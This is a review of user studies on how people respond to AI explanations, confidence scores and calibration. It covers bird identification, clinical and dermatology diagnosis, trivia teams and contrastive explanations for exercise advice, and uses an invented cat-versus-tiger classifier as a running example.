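IBM's designers had dismissed confidence scores, so the two studies seem to disagree, which may be because the tasks differ. A bird-watcher mainly has to decide whether to believe a name, while users of a business tool also have to decide what to do next. One Merlin user suggested replacing the percentage with a less specific answer, such as "this bird is in the Wren family". The invented classifier could do the same for the tabby by adding its cat and tiger probabilities and reporting "some kind of cat, 93 per cent".

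Two participants had been running counterfactual experiments without calling them that. They had clipped recordings or removed the location to see how the app's answer changed. One of them also wanted explanations to show what to change about a photograph to get a better answer from the app. This is an unusual use of a counterfactual because the user wants to help the system get the right answer, and the useful change might be a better angle or more light.

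More participants wanted explanations to learn to identify birds themselves (14) than to decide when to trust the app (7).

Kim and colleagues also showed each participant four kinds of explanation:

- **Heatmaps** drew the most mixed reactions. Half the participants found them too coarse, and a common remark was "It's just highlighting the bird". One asked why the highlighted region was important.
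- **Similar training photographs** were easy to understand, but many participants learned little from them, because they didn't show which features had counted.
- **Named concepts with numbers** resembled the way birders teach each other. The numbers put some people off, and one asked, "Like is 1.7 good?"
- **Prototypes**, which match parts of the photograph to parts of known birds, were the favourite of 14 participants.

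A user told that the sofa added 2.0 to the tabby's cat logit might well ask whether 2.0 is good. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they invented the explanations for real identifications. Participants' preferences show which formats people like, but not whether explanations faithful to the models would look as neat or improve anyone's identifications. Two participants worried that a convincing explanation would make a wrong identification harder to reject.

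### Doctors, nurses and patients

Clinicians also tend to ask what they should do with an output. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on the outputs in their existing routines, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of research on health professionals' views, found two studies in which staff wanted to understand the output and had no interest in the model.

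Other users ask about the system as a whole. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes interviews by Cai and colleagues with pathologists about an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know how accurate the tool was, what data it had learned from, and how conservative or liberal its decisions were. A conservative tool and a liberal one can be equally accurate, but a pathologist would want to double-check different results from each.

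In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, a clinician said they might click to find out why if the system rated a patient as high risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but would not need to if they agreed with the rating. This is a "why not?" question whose foil is the clinician's own judgement, which fits the idea that a designer can predict the foil from what the user expected. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse thought a bed assignment needed less explanation than a case of pneumonia that staff might confuse with COPD, a chronic lung disease. In the pneumonia case, COPD is the foil.

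Patients may want something else from an explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that used a clinical scenario to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones, possibly because patients, like the loan applicant in Wachter and colleagues' example, want to know what could have led to a different result. But satisfaction is not evidence of a better decision, and people imagining an illness may want different things from people who have one.

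### What people do with the number

A user can accept the high-scoring labels and check the rest without knowing the reasons behind the scores. This improves decisions only if people respond to the score and do better than the model on the cases they decide themselves.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people saw a confidence score for each recommendation. They were more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases in which the model had low confidence.

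An invented example shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose the classifier labels 100 photographs. On 70 of them, its scores average 0.94 and it gets 66 right. On the other 30, its scores average 0.60 and it gets 18 right, so the scores are well calibrated. Two users each follow the sensible policy of accepting the 70 high-scoring labels and judging the other 30 photographs themselves.

| | Correct on the 70 high-scoring photographs | Correct on the 30 low-scoring photographs | Total alone | Total when using the scores |
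|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 66 | 18 | 84 | |
| First user | 63 | 18 | 81 | 66 + 18 = 84 |
| Second user | 56 | 24 | 80 | 66 + 24 = 90 |

The first user does poorly on the same photographs as the classifier. This user gets 84 right by following the scores, the same number as by accepting every label without looking. The second user is slightly worse alone but is good at the photographs that the classifier does poorly on, and so gets 90 right. Better calibration wouldn't help the first user, who needs some ability or information that the classifier lacks.

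Adding an explanation doesn't necessarily supply that information. In another experiment that Poelitz and colleagues summarise, Bansal and colleagues (2021) compared explanations with a display of confidence alone. The explanations could encourage people to accept the AI's recommendations, but performance was no better than with the confidence display. This comparison is demanding and fair, because a confidence score takes much less work to produce than an explanation. An experiment that compares an explanation only with no help can't show that the explanation was worth the extra work.

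Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations made people better at accepting correct recommendations but no better at rejecting incorrect ones. People who become more willing to accept any recommendation will also accept more correct ones. An experiment therefore has to count both kinds of decision to detect overreliance (accepting a system's answer when it is wrong).

In an experiment similar to the cat and tiger example, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) showed people class probabilities while they sorted pictures of animals. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probabilities did not significantly improve how well people's trust matched the system's performance, especially when the animals were hard to tell apart, and in some cases made people more sceptical. A user who can't decide between two similar animals learns from the probabilities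 that the classifier had trouble too, but not which features to look at.

### Whether calibration changes behaviour

Calibration gives a score a dependable meaning, which might lead people to use it more. Nizri and colleagues tested this with two tasks, forecasting rain and approving loans. In the rain task, participants imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw the predicted chance of rain, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. They then learned whether it had rained and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Each person went through 20 cases.

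The uncalibrated rain model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.9 per cent. The researchers reduced this to 0.8 per cent with isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies while keeping their order. Accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent.

They also tried a correction for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of decision-making from behavioural economics, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A common formula for the perceived probability is

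w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The value of γ varies between populations, and Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. With that value, people treat 82 per cent like 70 per cent, and 10 per cent like 17 per cent. The correction runs the formula backwards, so to make someone act as if the chance were 82 per cent, the screen would have to show about 92 per cent.

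The rain task had 150 participants, 30 for each of five versions of the system:

1. the original model
2. the calibrated model
3. the calibrated model with the correction for perception
4. the original model with that correction
5. a control with probabilities like those of the third version, but with outcomes chosen at random.

In both tasks, people's decisions correlated significantly more strongly with the predictions in the third version than in any other version. Calibration alone was not enough to achieve this. Trust ratings showed no apparent difference between versions, so asking people whether they trust a system may reveal little about how they will use it.

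Participants saw whether each forecast came true. In the control, where outcomes were random, similar numbers had less influence, which suggests that people were also responding to the system's record. In an earlier experiment, Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence influenced people's beliefs about whether an answer was correct, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

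Still, matching decisions more closely to predictions helps only if the predictions are good enough to follow. The correction also undoes the calibration, since it would rain on about 82 per cent of the days marked 92 per cent. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) go further and argue that a model can improve people's final decisions by displaying higher confidence than is warranted. This might work when the model is good and people are too reluctant to follow its predictions. But when the model is wrong, exaggerating its confidence makes the error more persuasive.

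### Past performance on similar cases

Showing users how the system did on similar past cases is more promising. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Information about its performance on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Stating its overall accuracy, which the paper describes as the most common approach in practice, did not.

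The tabby and the striped blanket both get "cat, 82 per cent", but if the program groups past photographs by their features, the two match different groups. The program might report that the classifier was right on 46 of 50 earlier photographs with plenty of whiskers and fur, but on only 5 of 20 with hardly any fur and a large sofa. That would give the user a reason to doubt the blanket's label. Overall accuracy can't give the user that reason, because it is the same figure for every photograph.

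The record depends heavily on how the program decides which cases are similar. If it grouped all striped objects on sofas together, the tabby and the blanket would share a record again. The program also needs enough past cases with known answers, which may be scarce for the unusual inputs that users worry about.

The participants made better decisions but didn't report understanding the system any better. That is a good result for a user who only has to decide whether to rely on a label. But the classifier's record on similar photographs doesn't show that the sofa raised the cat logit, so it doesn't answer "why cat rather than tiger?".

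### Putting the model's doubt into words

A system can express doubt in a sentence instead of a percentage, or explain where the doubt comes from. For the tabby, it might explain that the stripes favour tiger. Without the stripes, the tiger probability would fall from 0.11 to 0.04, but the cat score would rise only from 0.82 to 0.84, because dog would still have 0.11. An explanation of the label, rather than the doubt, would have to mention the sofa.

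Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), addresses the sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking. Sun distinguishes three easily confused qualities of an explanation: whether it is understandable, whether it helps users reach their goals, and whether it is faithful to the model. A fluent explanation of a model's uncertainty could be understandable without being useful or faithful.

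Poelitz and colleagues measured how people respond to a warning of doubt. In their puzzle task, a person sees a target pattern and describes the pieces to an AI model, which chooses from 24 similar pieces that the person can't see. In the experiment, 210 people read records of these exchanges and judged whether the model had picked the right piece.

When participants saw only the model's original messages, which often just repeated the person's description, they accepted 78 per cent of the wrong choices. In their ratings, they distinguished right choices from wrong ones no better than chance. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and also expressed uncertainty when they knew the choice was wrong. With these messages, participants accepted 36 per cent of the wrong choices and still accepted 74 per cent of the correct ones.

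No real system can identify which of its answers are wrong, so the researchers also tried placing the warnings according to the model's own uncertainty. This signal had an AUROC of only about 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Participants deferred to the warnings but didn't make better decisions, and the researchers conclude that such warnings can do more harm than good. They cite an earlier experiment by Kim and others, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers but didn't make people more accurate. So a well-worded warning can be effective, but its value, like that of a confidence score, depends on whether the model is less certain when it is wrong.

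### When the model is confident and wrong

A model's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. In one set of puzzle recordings, the probabilities that a model assigned to its own actions averaged 0.97, but only 53 per cent of its choices were correct. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one reduced the expected calibration error from 0.44 to 0.15. But these estimates still missed one important kind of error. When the researchers tested three newer models, adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 per cent and hardly changed the stated uncertainty. A user who relied on that uncertainty would have had little warning that the model might confuse similar-looking things, such as a cat and a tiger.

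The models' uncertainty did rise as the instructions became vaguer, and their error rate rose too, from zero to 77 per cent. A score can therefore be informative about one source of error and nearly useless for another, and its average calibration doesn't show which sources it covers.

Disagreement between the user and the system is a hard test for a confidence score, because that is when the user most needs help choosing. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built on language models. On some questions, each team first agreed on an answer without help, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Overall, the mixed teams did better than either people or AI alone.

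When the people and the AI disagreed, however, using the AI's confidence to pick the correct answer worked about as well as chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One agent suggested carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and the other suggested nitrogen with 87 per cent. The team kept its answer, but it would have lost the points if it had followed the highest score. The agents came from different developers, so 93 per cent from one did not necessarily mean more than 87 per cent from the other.

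Agreement could mislead people too. When an AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up a correct suggestion more often, 64.5 per cent of the time, and highly skilled teams were particularly susceptible. These rates may not apply elsewhere, because Gor and colleagues chose questions that were hard for people, for AI or for both, and the agents used models, such as GPT-4.1, that newer ones have overtaken. The bias doesn't depend on a particular model, though. A user who mistakes the striped blanket for a cat and then reads "cat, 82 per cent" has less reason to look again than one who sees no label.

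## Whether contrastive and counterfactual explanations help people

Many explanations help people no more than the system's answer does by itself. The most encouraging results for contrastive and counterfactual explanations come from experiments in which people practise with explanations and then do the task alone.

### Against the bare answer

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. Their 27 participants each solved up to 16 visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, and finally saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a passage written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of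 the puzzle that had influenced the AI.

| Stage | Correct | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation added | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so people would probably have done better by copying it. Participants who started out more confident were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it conflicted with theirs.

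With only 27 people, the study could have missed a small benefit. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 100 people in five groups, using ten hard puzzles. The AI got six right, so copying it every time would have scored 60 per cent. One group worked alone and scored 24.6 per cent. Another saw only the AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probabilities of all the options. The four groups that saw the AI's answer scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

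The probabilities contained information that people didn't fully use. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a program would have scored 69.5 per cent if it had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. They calculated this afterwards from the answers of the group that saw probabilities, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people.

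Logic questions gave a very different result. In a third experiment, 80 people answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only its answer scored 48.5 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation written by a language model scored 72.5 per cent. The score was 55.5 per cent with explanations written by human experts and 47.0 per cent with probabilities.

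The language model's explanations also helped people to correct the AI's mistakes, which they did 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent when they saw only the answer. One possible reason is that a reader can check a verbal argument against the question step by step, whereas a heatmap doesn't contain an argument to check. There were only 20 people in each group, however. (The test statistics for accuracy and for correcting mistakes are also identical in the paper, so one set is probably a copying error.)

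### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature Medicine*) reports a similar comparison with photographs and far more people. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier was right about 10 of each person's 12 photographs.

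Everyone saw the classifier's label. Some people saw only the confidence score alongside it, while others saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar photographs with the same label, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed after they saw this help.

| Help | Overall | When the classifier was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
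| Label and confidence score | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Overall, people did best with written explanations, but the differences between the four kinds of help were not statistically significant. When the classifier was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy significantly more than the label and score alone. They made people follow the classifier more, which helps only if the classifier is usually right. If people had responded the same way to a classifier that was right about 61 per cent of the time, the gains and losses from written explanations would have cancelled out.

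In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma. The language model that had to explain this label wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, so this sounded plausible to someone who couldn't judge how much it mattered here. Xu and colleagues describe the explanation as biased towards melanoma. A contrastive explanation would also have had to give the features that favoured a harmless mole, but Xu and colleagues didn't test one.

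In another experiment, 153 primary-care doctors had to type in their top three diagnoses for each photograph. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5 per cent of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was largest with the label and confidence score alone, at 25.8 points, and smallest with written explanations, at 17.7. In MIT's news report on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. That is true of the averages, but in the preprint the difference between the label and score alone and written explanations was not statistically significant.

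Wrong suggestions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. But the doctors were right only about one time in nine to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall much. They also passed over many good suggestions. With the AI's help, their first choice was right about a third of the time, although the AI was right in about 79 per cent of cases. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for the role of expertise, because a larger share of the students than of the doctors were right only when the AI was right.

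Written explanations did help doctors in one way, by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy. When the classifier was wrong, written explanations made lay people's confidence match their accuracy less closely. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, says a likely consequence is that a patient arrives convinced of a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor has to correct it as well as find the right one.

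### Preference and persuasion

People often like contrastive and counterfactual explanations, as did the stand-ins for patients in the study with physicians. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, summarises an earlier experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In that experiment, clinicians who talked through their decisions found comparisons of alternative treatments particularly persuasive.

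A persuasive explanation is only useful if the system's answer is right. The explanation of the asymmetrical mole was persuasive too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, when it explained its answers. That is encouraging if they were also more accurate with explanations, but in the three-stage puzzle experiment confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

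Reviews that combine different outcomes can therefore make explanations look more helpful than they are. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, separates the outcomes. For each outcome, the table covers the studies that explicitly measured it.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
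| Whether clinicians could act on the output | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision-making | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The share of positive results was smaller for decision-making than for preference, and by far the smallest for safety, which only six studies measured. The result for understanding is weaker than it looks because many of those studies measured it by asking clinicians to rate how clear an explanation was. In one study that tested comprehension, clinicians' understanding varied widely across six kinds of output and often differed from their own assessment of it.

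### Predicting what the classifier will do

A more objective test of understanding is whether people can predict the classifier's answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gave this test to 1,150 people. Participants saw five example photographs with the classifier's labels, and some of them also saw a heatmap for each photograph. They then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new photographs, without heatmaps. They did this three times, with new example photographs each time.

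Hiding the heatmaps during the test was important because a heatmap can reveal the label without helping people understand how the classifier works. For example, it might always highlight the left side for one class and the right side for the other.

There were three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Half its labels were wrong, so people who simply recognised the animals would have predicted only half of them.
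- **Leaves.** The classifier separated two plant families that people without training can't easily tell apart by shape.
- **Foxes.** An ImageNet network often confused the kit fox with the red fox, and half the labels in the test were wrong.

Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy of people who had seen heatmaps by the accuracy of people who had seen only the labels. In the table, 1.00 means the heatmaps made no difference over the three rounds. The first three rows are attribution methods, and the last is a control, a map of the parts of a photograph that tend to attract people's attention, computed without using the classifier.

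| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM worked best for huskies and wolves. In the second round, people who had seen its maps correctly predicted 85.7 per cent of the labels, against 66.2 per cent for people who had seen none. The control map shows that the benefit didn't come merely from having something extra to look at. This is good evidence that a heatmap can reveal a classifier's reliance on the background. A similar map might show a user that the invented classifier depends on the sofa.

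None of the six attribution methods in the study helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues considered several reasons, and the best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, a person still doesn't know what about the ears matters. The fox maps were no more complicated, and they were no less faithful by the usual measure, pixel deletion. Maps that scored well on this measure were often among the less useful ones in the other two tasks.

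This explanation is plausible but rests on only three tasks. It also counts against contrastive heatmaps, which have the same limitation and which people are most likely to need when two classes are similar. Colin and colleagues conclude that users may need other kinds of information. The obvious candidates are explanations that name concepts or show an altered image.

The evidence for counterfactual explanations is not encouraging so far. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with artificial images, whose designers knew which properties the classifier depended on. Participants tried to identify those properties using concept-based or counterfactual explanations, but with none of the explanations did they do better than people who had no explanation. The tasks differ, so such explanations might still help with the foxes, but people who see a realistic altered image won't necessarily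 find the property that changed the label.

### Teaching people to recognise birds

The region-swap method, which finds which patches to swap between two photographs to change the label, has done somewhat better as a teaching aid. Goyal and colleagues taught people to tell pairs of bird species apart. In each session, a person practised on nine photographs and then identified five more from memory. People who chose the wrong species during practice saw one of three kinds of feedback: a message that they were wrong, that message with a Grad-CAM heatmap, or that message with the regions the swap method had picked.

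Learners chose between two species, so the foil was always their own wrong answer. The feedback therefore addressed the mistake they had just made, without anyone having to request or predict a foil.

| Feedback during practice | Correct in the test |
|---|---|
| Told the answer was wrong | 71.09% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 74.29% |
| Region swap | 78.77% |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that counterfactual explanations can help teach people, but their evidence is weak. They report that region swaps beat the plain message at a confidence level of 87 per cent, below the usual standard of 95, and beat the heatmap at only 51 per cent. The 26 participants completed about 160 sessions. If the sessions were split evenly among the conditions, the advantage over the heatmap was about 12 test answers.

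The participants were graduate students in machine learning, who might find such images easier to interpret than other people would. In a follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 61.7 per cent without explanations and 72.4 per cent with region swaps. This improvement was larger than the students', but the group was small and the follow-up didn't include heatmaps.

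Vandenhende and colleagues also taught people to identify birds, using a version of the method that favours swaps between matching parts. They report that lay people did better with it than with the original region swaps or with SCOUT, which combines heatmaps of two photographs. This makes sense, because two beaks are easier to compare than a head and a pair of legs. The result suggests that matching parts helps people learn about birds, but it does not show that matching explains the classifier better.

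### Explanations that predict the user's mistake

The strongest evidence for contrastive explanations comes from an experiment on exercise advice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) used the answer people were likely to give as the foil.

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a series of invented people. One was Natalie, who is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. She enjoys indoor and group activities. The AI suggested pilates. According to the explanation participants saw, many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for building muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

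The researchers produced these explanations in five steps:

1. An expert in exercise science chose the best exercises for a range of invented people. A program used the choices to learn how much weight the expert gave to intensity, to goals such as flexibility, and to preferences such as exercising indoors.
2. Crowd workers chose exercises for invented people without any help. The program learned from these choices how much weight lay people gave to the same things.
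3. For each new case, the program scored all seven exercises using the lay weights. The foil was the exercise with the highest score, leaving out the one that the AI suggested.
4. The program compared the AI's suggestion with the foil, using the expert's weights, to find where each was better.
5. A language model turned the result into a short explanation.

The second and third steps, which predict the foil, are what set this method apart. The fourth step is the same subtraction that divided the margin between cat and tiger. For each property i, such as flexibility, it calculates

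expert's weightᵢ × (fit of the suggested exerciseᵢ − fit of the foilᵢ)

Properties with a result of zero don't appear in the explanation.

The analysis included 628 people in five groups. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's suggestion with a one-sided explanation, which listed everything in its favour without mentioning an alternative. A third saw contrastive explanations with the predicted foil, and a fourth saw the same kind of explanation with a randomly chosen foil. The last group answered first and then saw a contrastive explanation that used their own answer as the foil. (If they had already agreed with the AI, they saw a one-sided explanation instead.)

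Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 questions with their group's form of help, then five more alone. The AI was right 71.4 per cent of the time. The first column of results shows scores on the last five questions, adjusted for scores on the first five. The second shows how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Group | Correct alone afterwards | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
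|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, own answer as foil | 43% | 59% |

People who had practised with predicted foils did significantly better on their own than those who had practised with one-sided explanations. The difference was 8 percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five, which is modest but not bad for 14 practice questions. The group with one-sided explanations didn't do significantly better than the group with no AI.

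The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from having any foil or from having a likely one. Predicted foils did 6 points better than random ones, but the difference was only marginally significant. Random foils did only 2 points better than one-sided explanations. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suits some of a person's needs, so their random foils were fairly sensible. A random foil would probably do much worse in medicine, where most possible treatments would be obviously wrong for a given patient.

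Predicted foils also did slightly better than people's own answers, which is surprising because a person's own answer is the foil they have in mind. The difference wasn't significant. It may be due to chance, or to people who answered first seeing fewer contrasts, since they saw one-sided explanations whenever they agreed with the AI.

(Buçinca and colleagues also excluded people who scored below 20 per cent with the AI's help, a rule that couldn't apply to the group without AI. This may make all four kinds of explanation look a little better against no AI, but it shouldn't much affect the comparisons among the explanations.)

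### Accuracy and overreliance in the same experiment

With the AI's help, people were right 56 per cent of the time with predicted foils and 58 per cent with one-sided explanations. The difference was not significant, and Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the gain in skill came without a loss of accuracy. The confidence interval runs from 0.39 standard deviations worse with predicted foils to 0.10 better, which rules out a large loss but not a small one.

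Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people with its help were right only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without it. The design may be partly responsible, because whenever the AI made a mistake, the foil was also wrong, and usually worse, so the explanation gave people a choice between two wrong answers.

A foil that is sometimes right might work better. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which people saw reasons why a claim might be true alongside reasons why it might be false. Seeing both reduced their reliance on a language model's wrong answers. In the exercise experiment, the explanations always gave reasons why the AI's suggestion was better than the foil, even when it wasn't.

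People's feelings about the task were a poor guide to what they had learned. Those who saw contrastive explanations before answering felt they had more choice than those who saw one-sided ones. Those whose own answers served as the foil felt less competent and less connected to the AI, perhaps because they were repeatedly told that they had chosen badly. But feeling competent did not correlate with learning, and people who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less. People who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, tended to be more accurate but also to overrely on it more.

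### From birds and exercise to other settings

The people in the bird and exercise experiments learned to do a task, not to predict a classifier. Explanations can teach a task only if the system's reasons are good ones. In these experiments they were, since Pilates does improve flexibility and a red wing spot does help to identify a red-winged blackbird. If people learned from the invented classifier's explanation "cat rather than tiger, because of the sofa", they would become better at predicting its labels but worse at recognising cats.

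An explanation can therefore succeed at one purpose and fail at the other. Grad-CAM helped people predict what the husky classifier would do because it showed that the classifier relied on the background, which is a bad reason. The same maps would be a terrible way to learn about huskies. Someone using an explanation to teach has to check the classifier's reasons first, while someone looking for faults needs to see the bad reasons too.

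Predicting the foil also requires human answers to train on. This is feasible for exercise advice, where crowd workers can answer the questions cheaply, and for medical decisions, where the foil could be the treatment recommended by existing guidelines. Prediction is harder when people make many different mistakes. The crowd workers' choices of exercise varied a lot, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest modelling each user separately. With only two classes, as in the bird lessons and the melanoma task, the foil is the other class, so prediction adds little.

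The gains may not be equal for everyone. After practising with predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were right 52 per cent of the time on their own, compared with 42 per cent for those who scored low. The exercise experiment didn't recruit participants for their expertise, and the skin study gives reason to expect that experts would respond differently. The exercise experiment also tested people immediately after practice, so it doesn't show whether the gains lasted.

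It is also unclear whether a system should ask for the user's answer before showing its own. Zewe suggests doing so in medicine, and having the AI then point out other conditions to consider. In the skin study, people who saw the AI's suggestion first tended to depend on it more, although their final accuracy was about the same. In the exercise experiment, asking first didn't reduce overreliance and made the experience less pleasant. Buçinca and colleagues note that earlier studies with one-sided explanations found less overreliance when people answered first. They suspect that an explanation of why a person's answer is worse than the AI's is more persuasive than a general argument for the AI's answer. This added persuasiveness may cancel the benefit of thinking about the question first.

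There is little evidence on whether explanations help people in hospitals. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies of AI for medical images taken at the patient's side. Fifteen didn't mention explanations, and three used them only while developing the system. The other two showed explanations to health workers, one as heatmaps and the other as boxes with confidence scores. None of the 20 tested whether health workers understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them.
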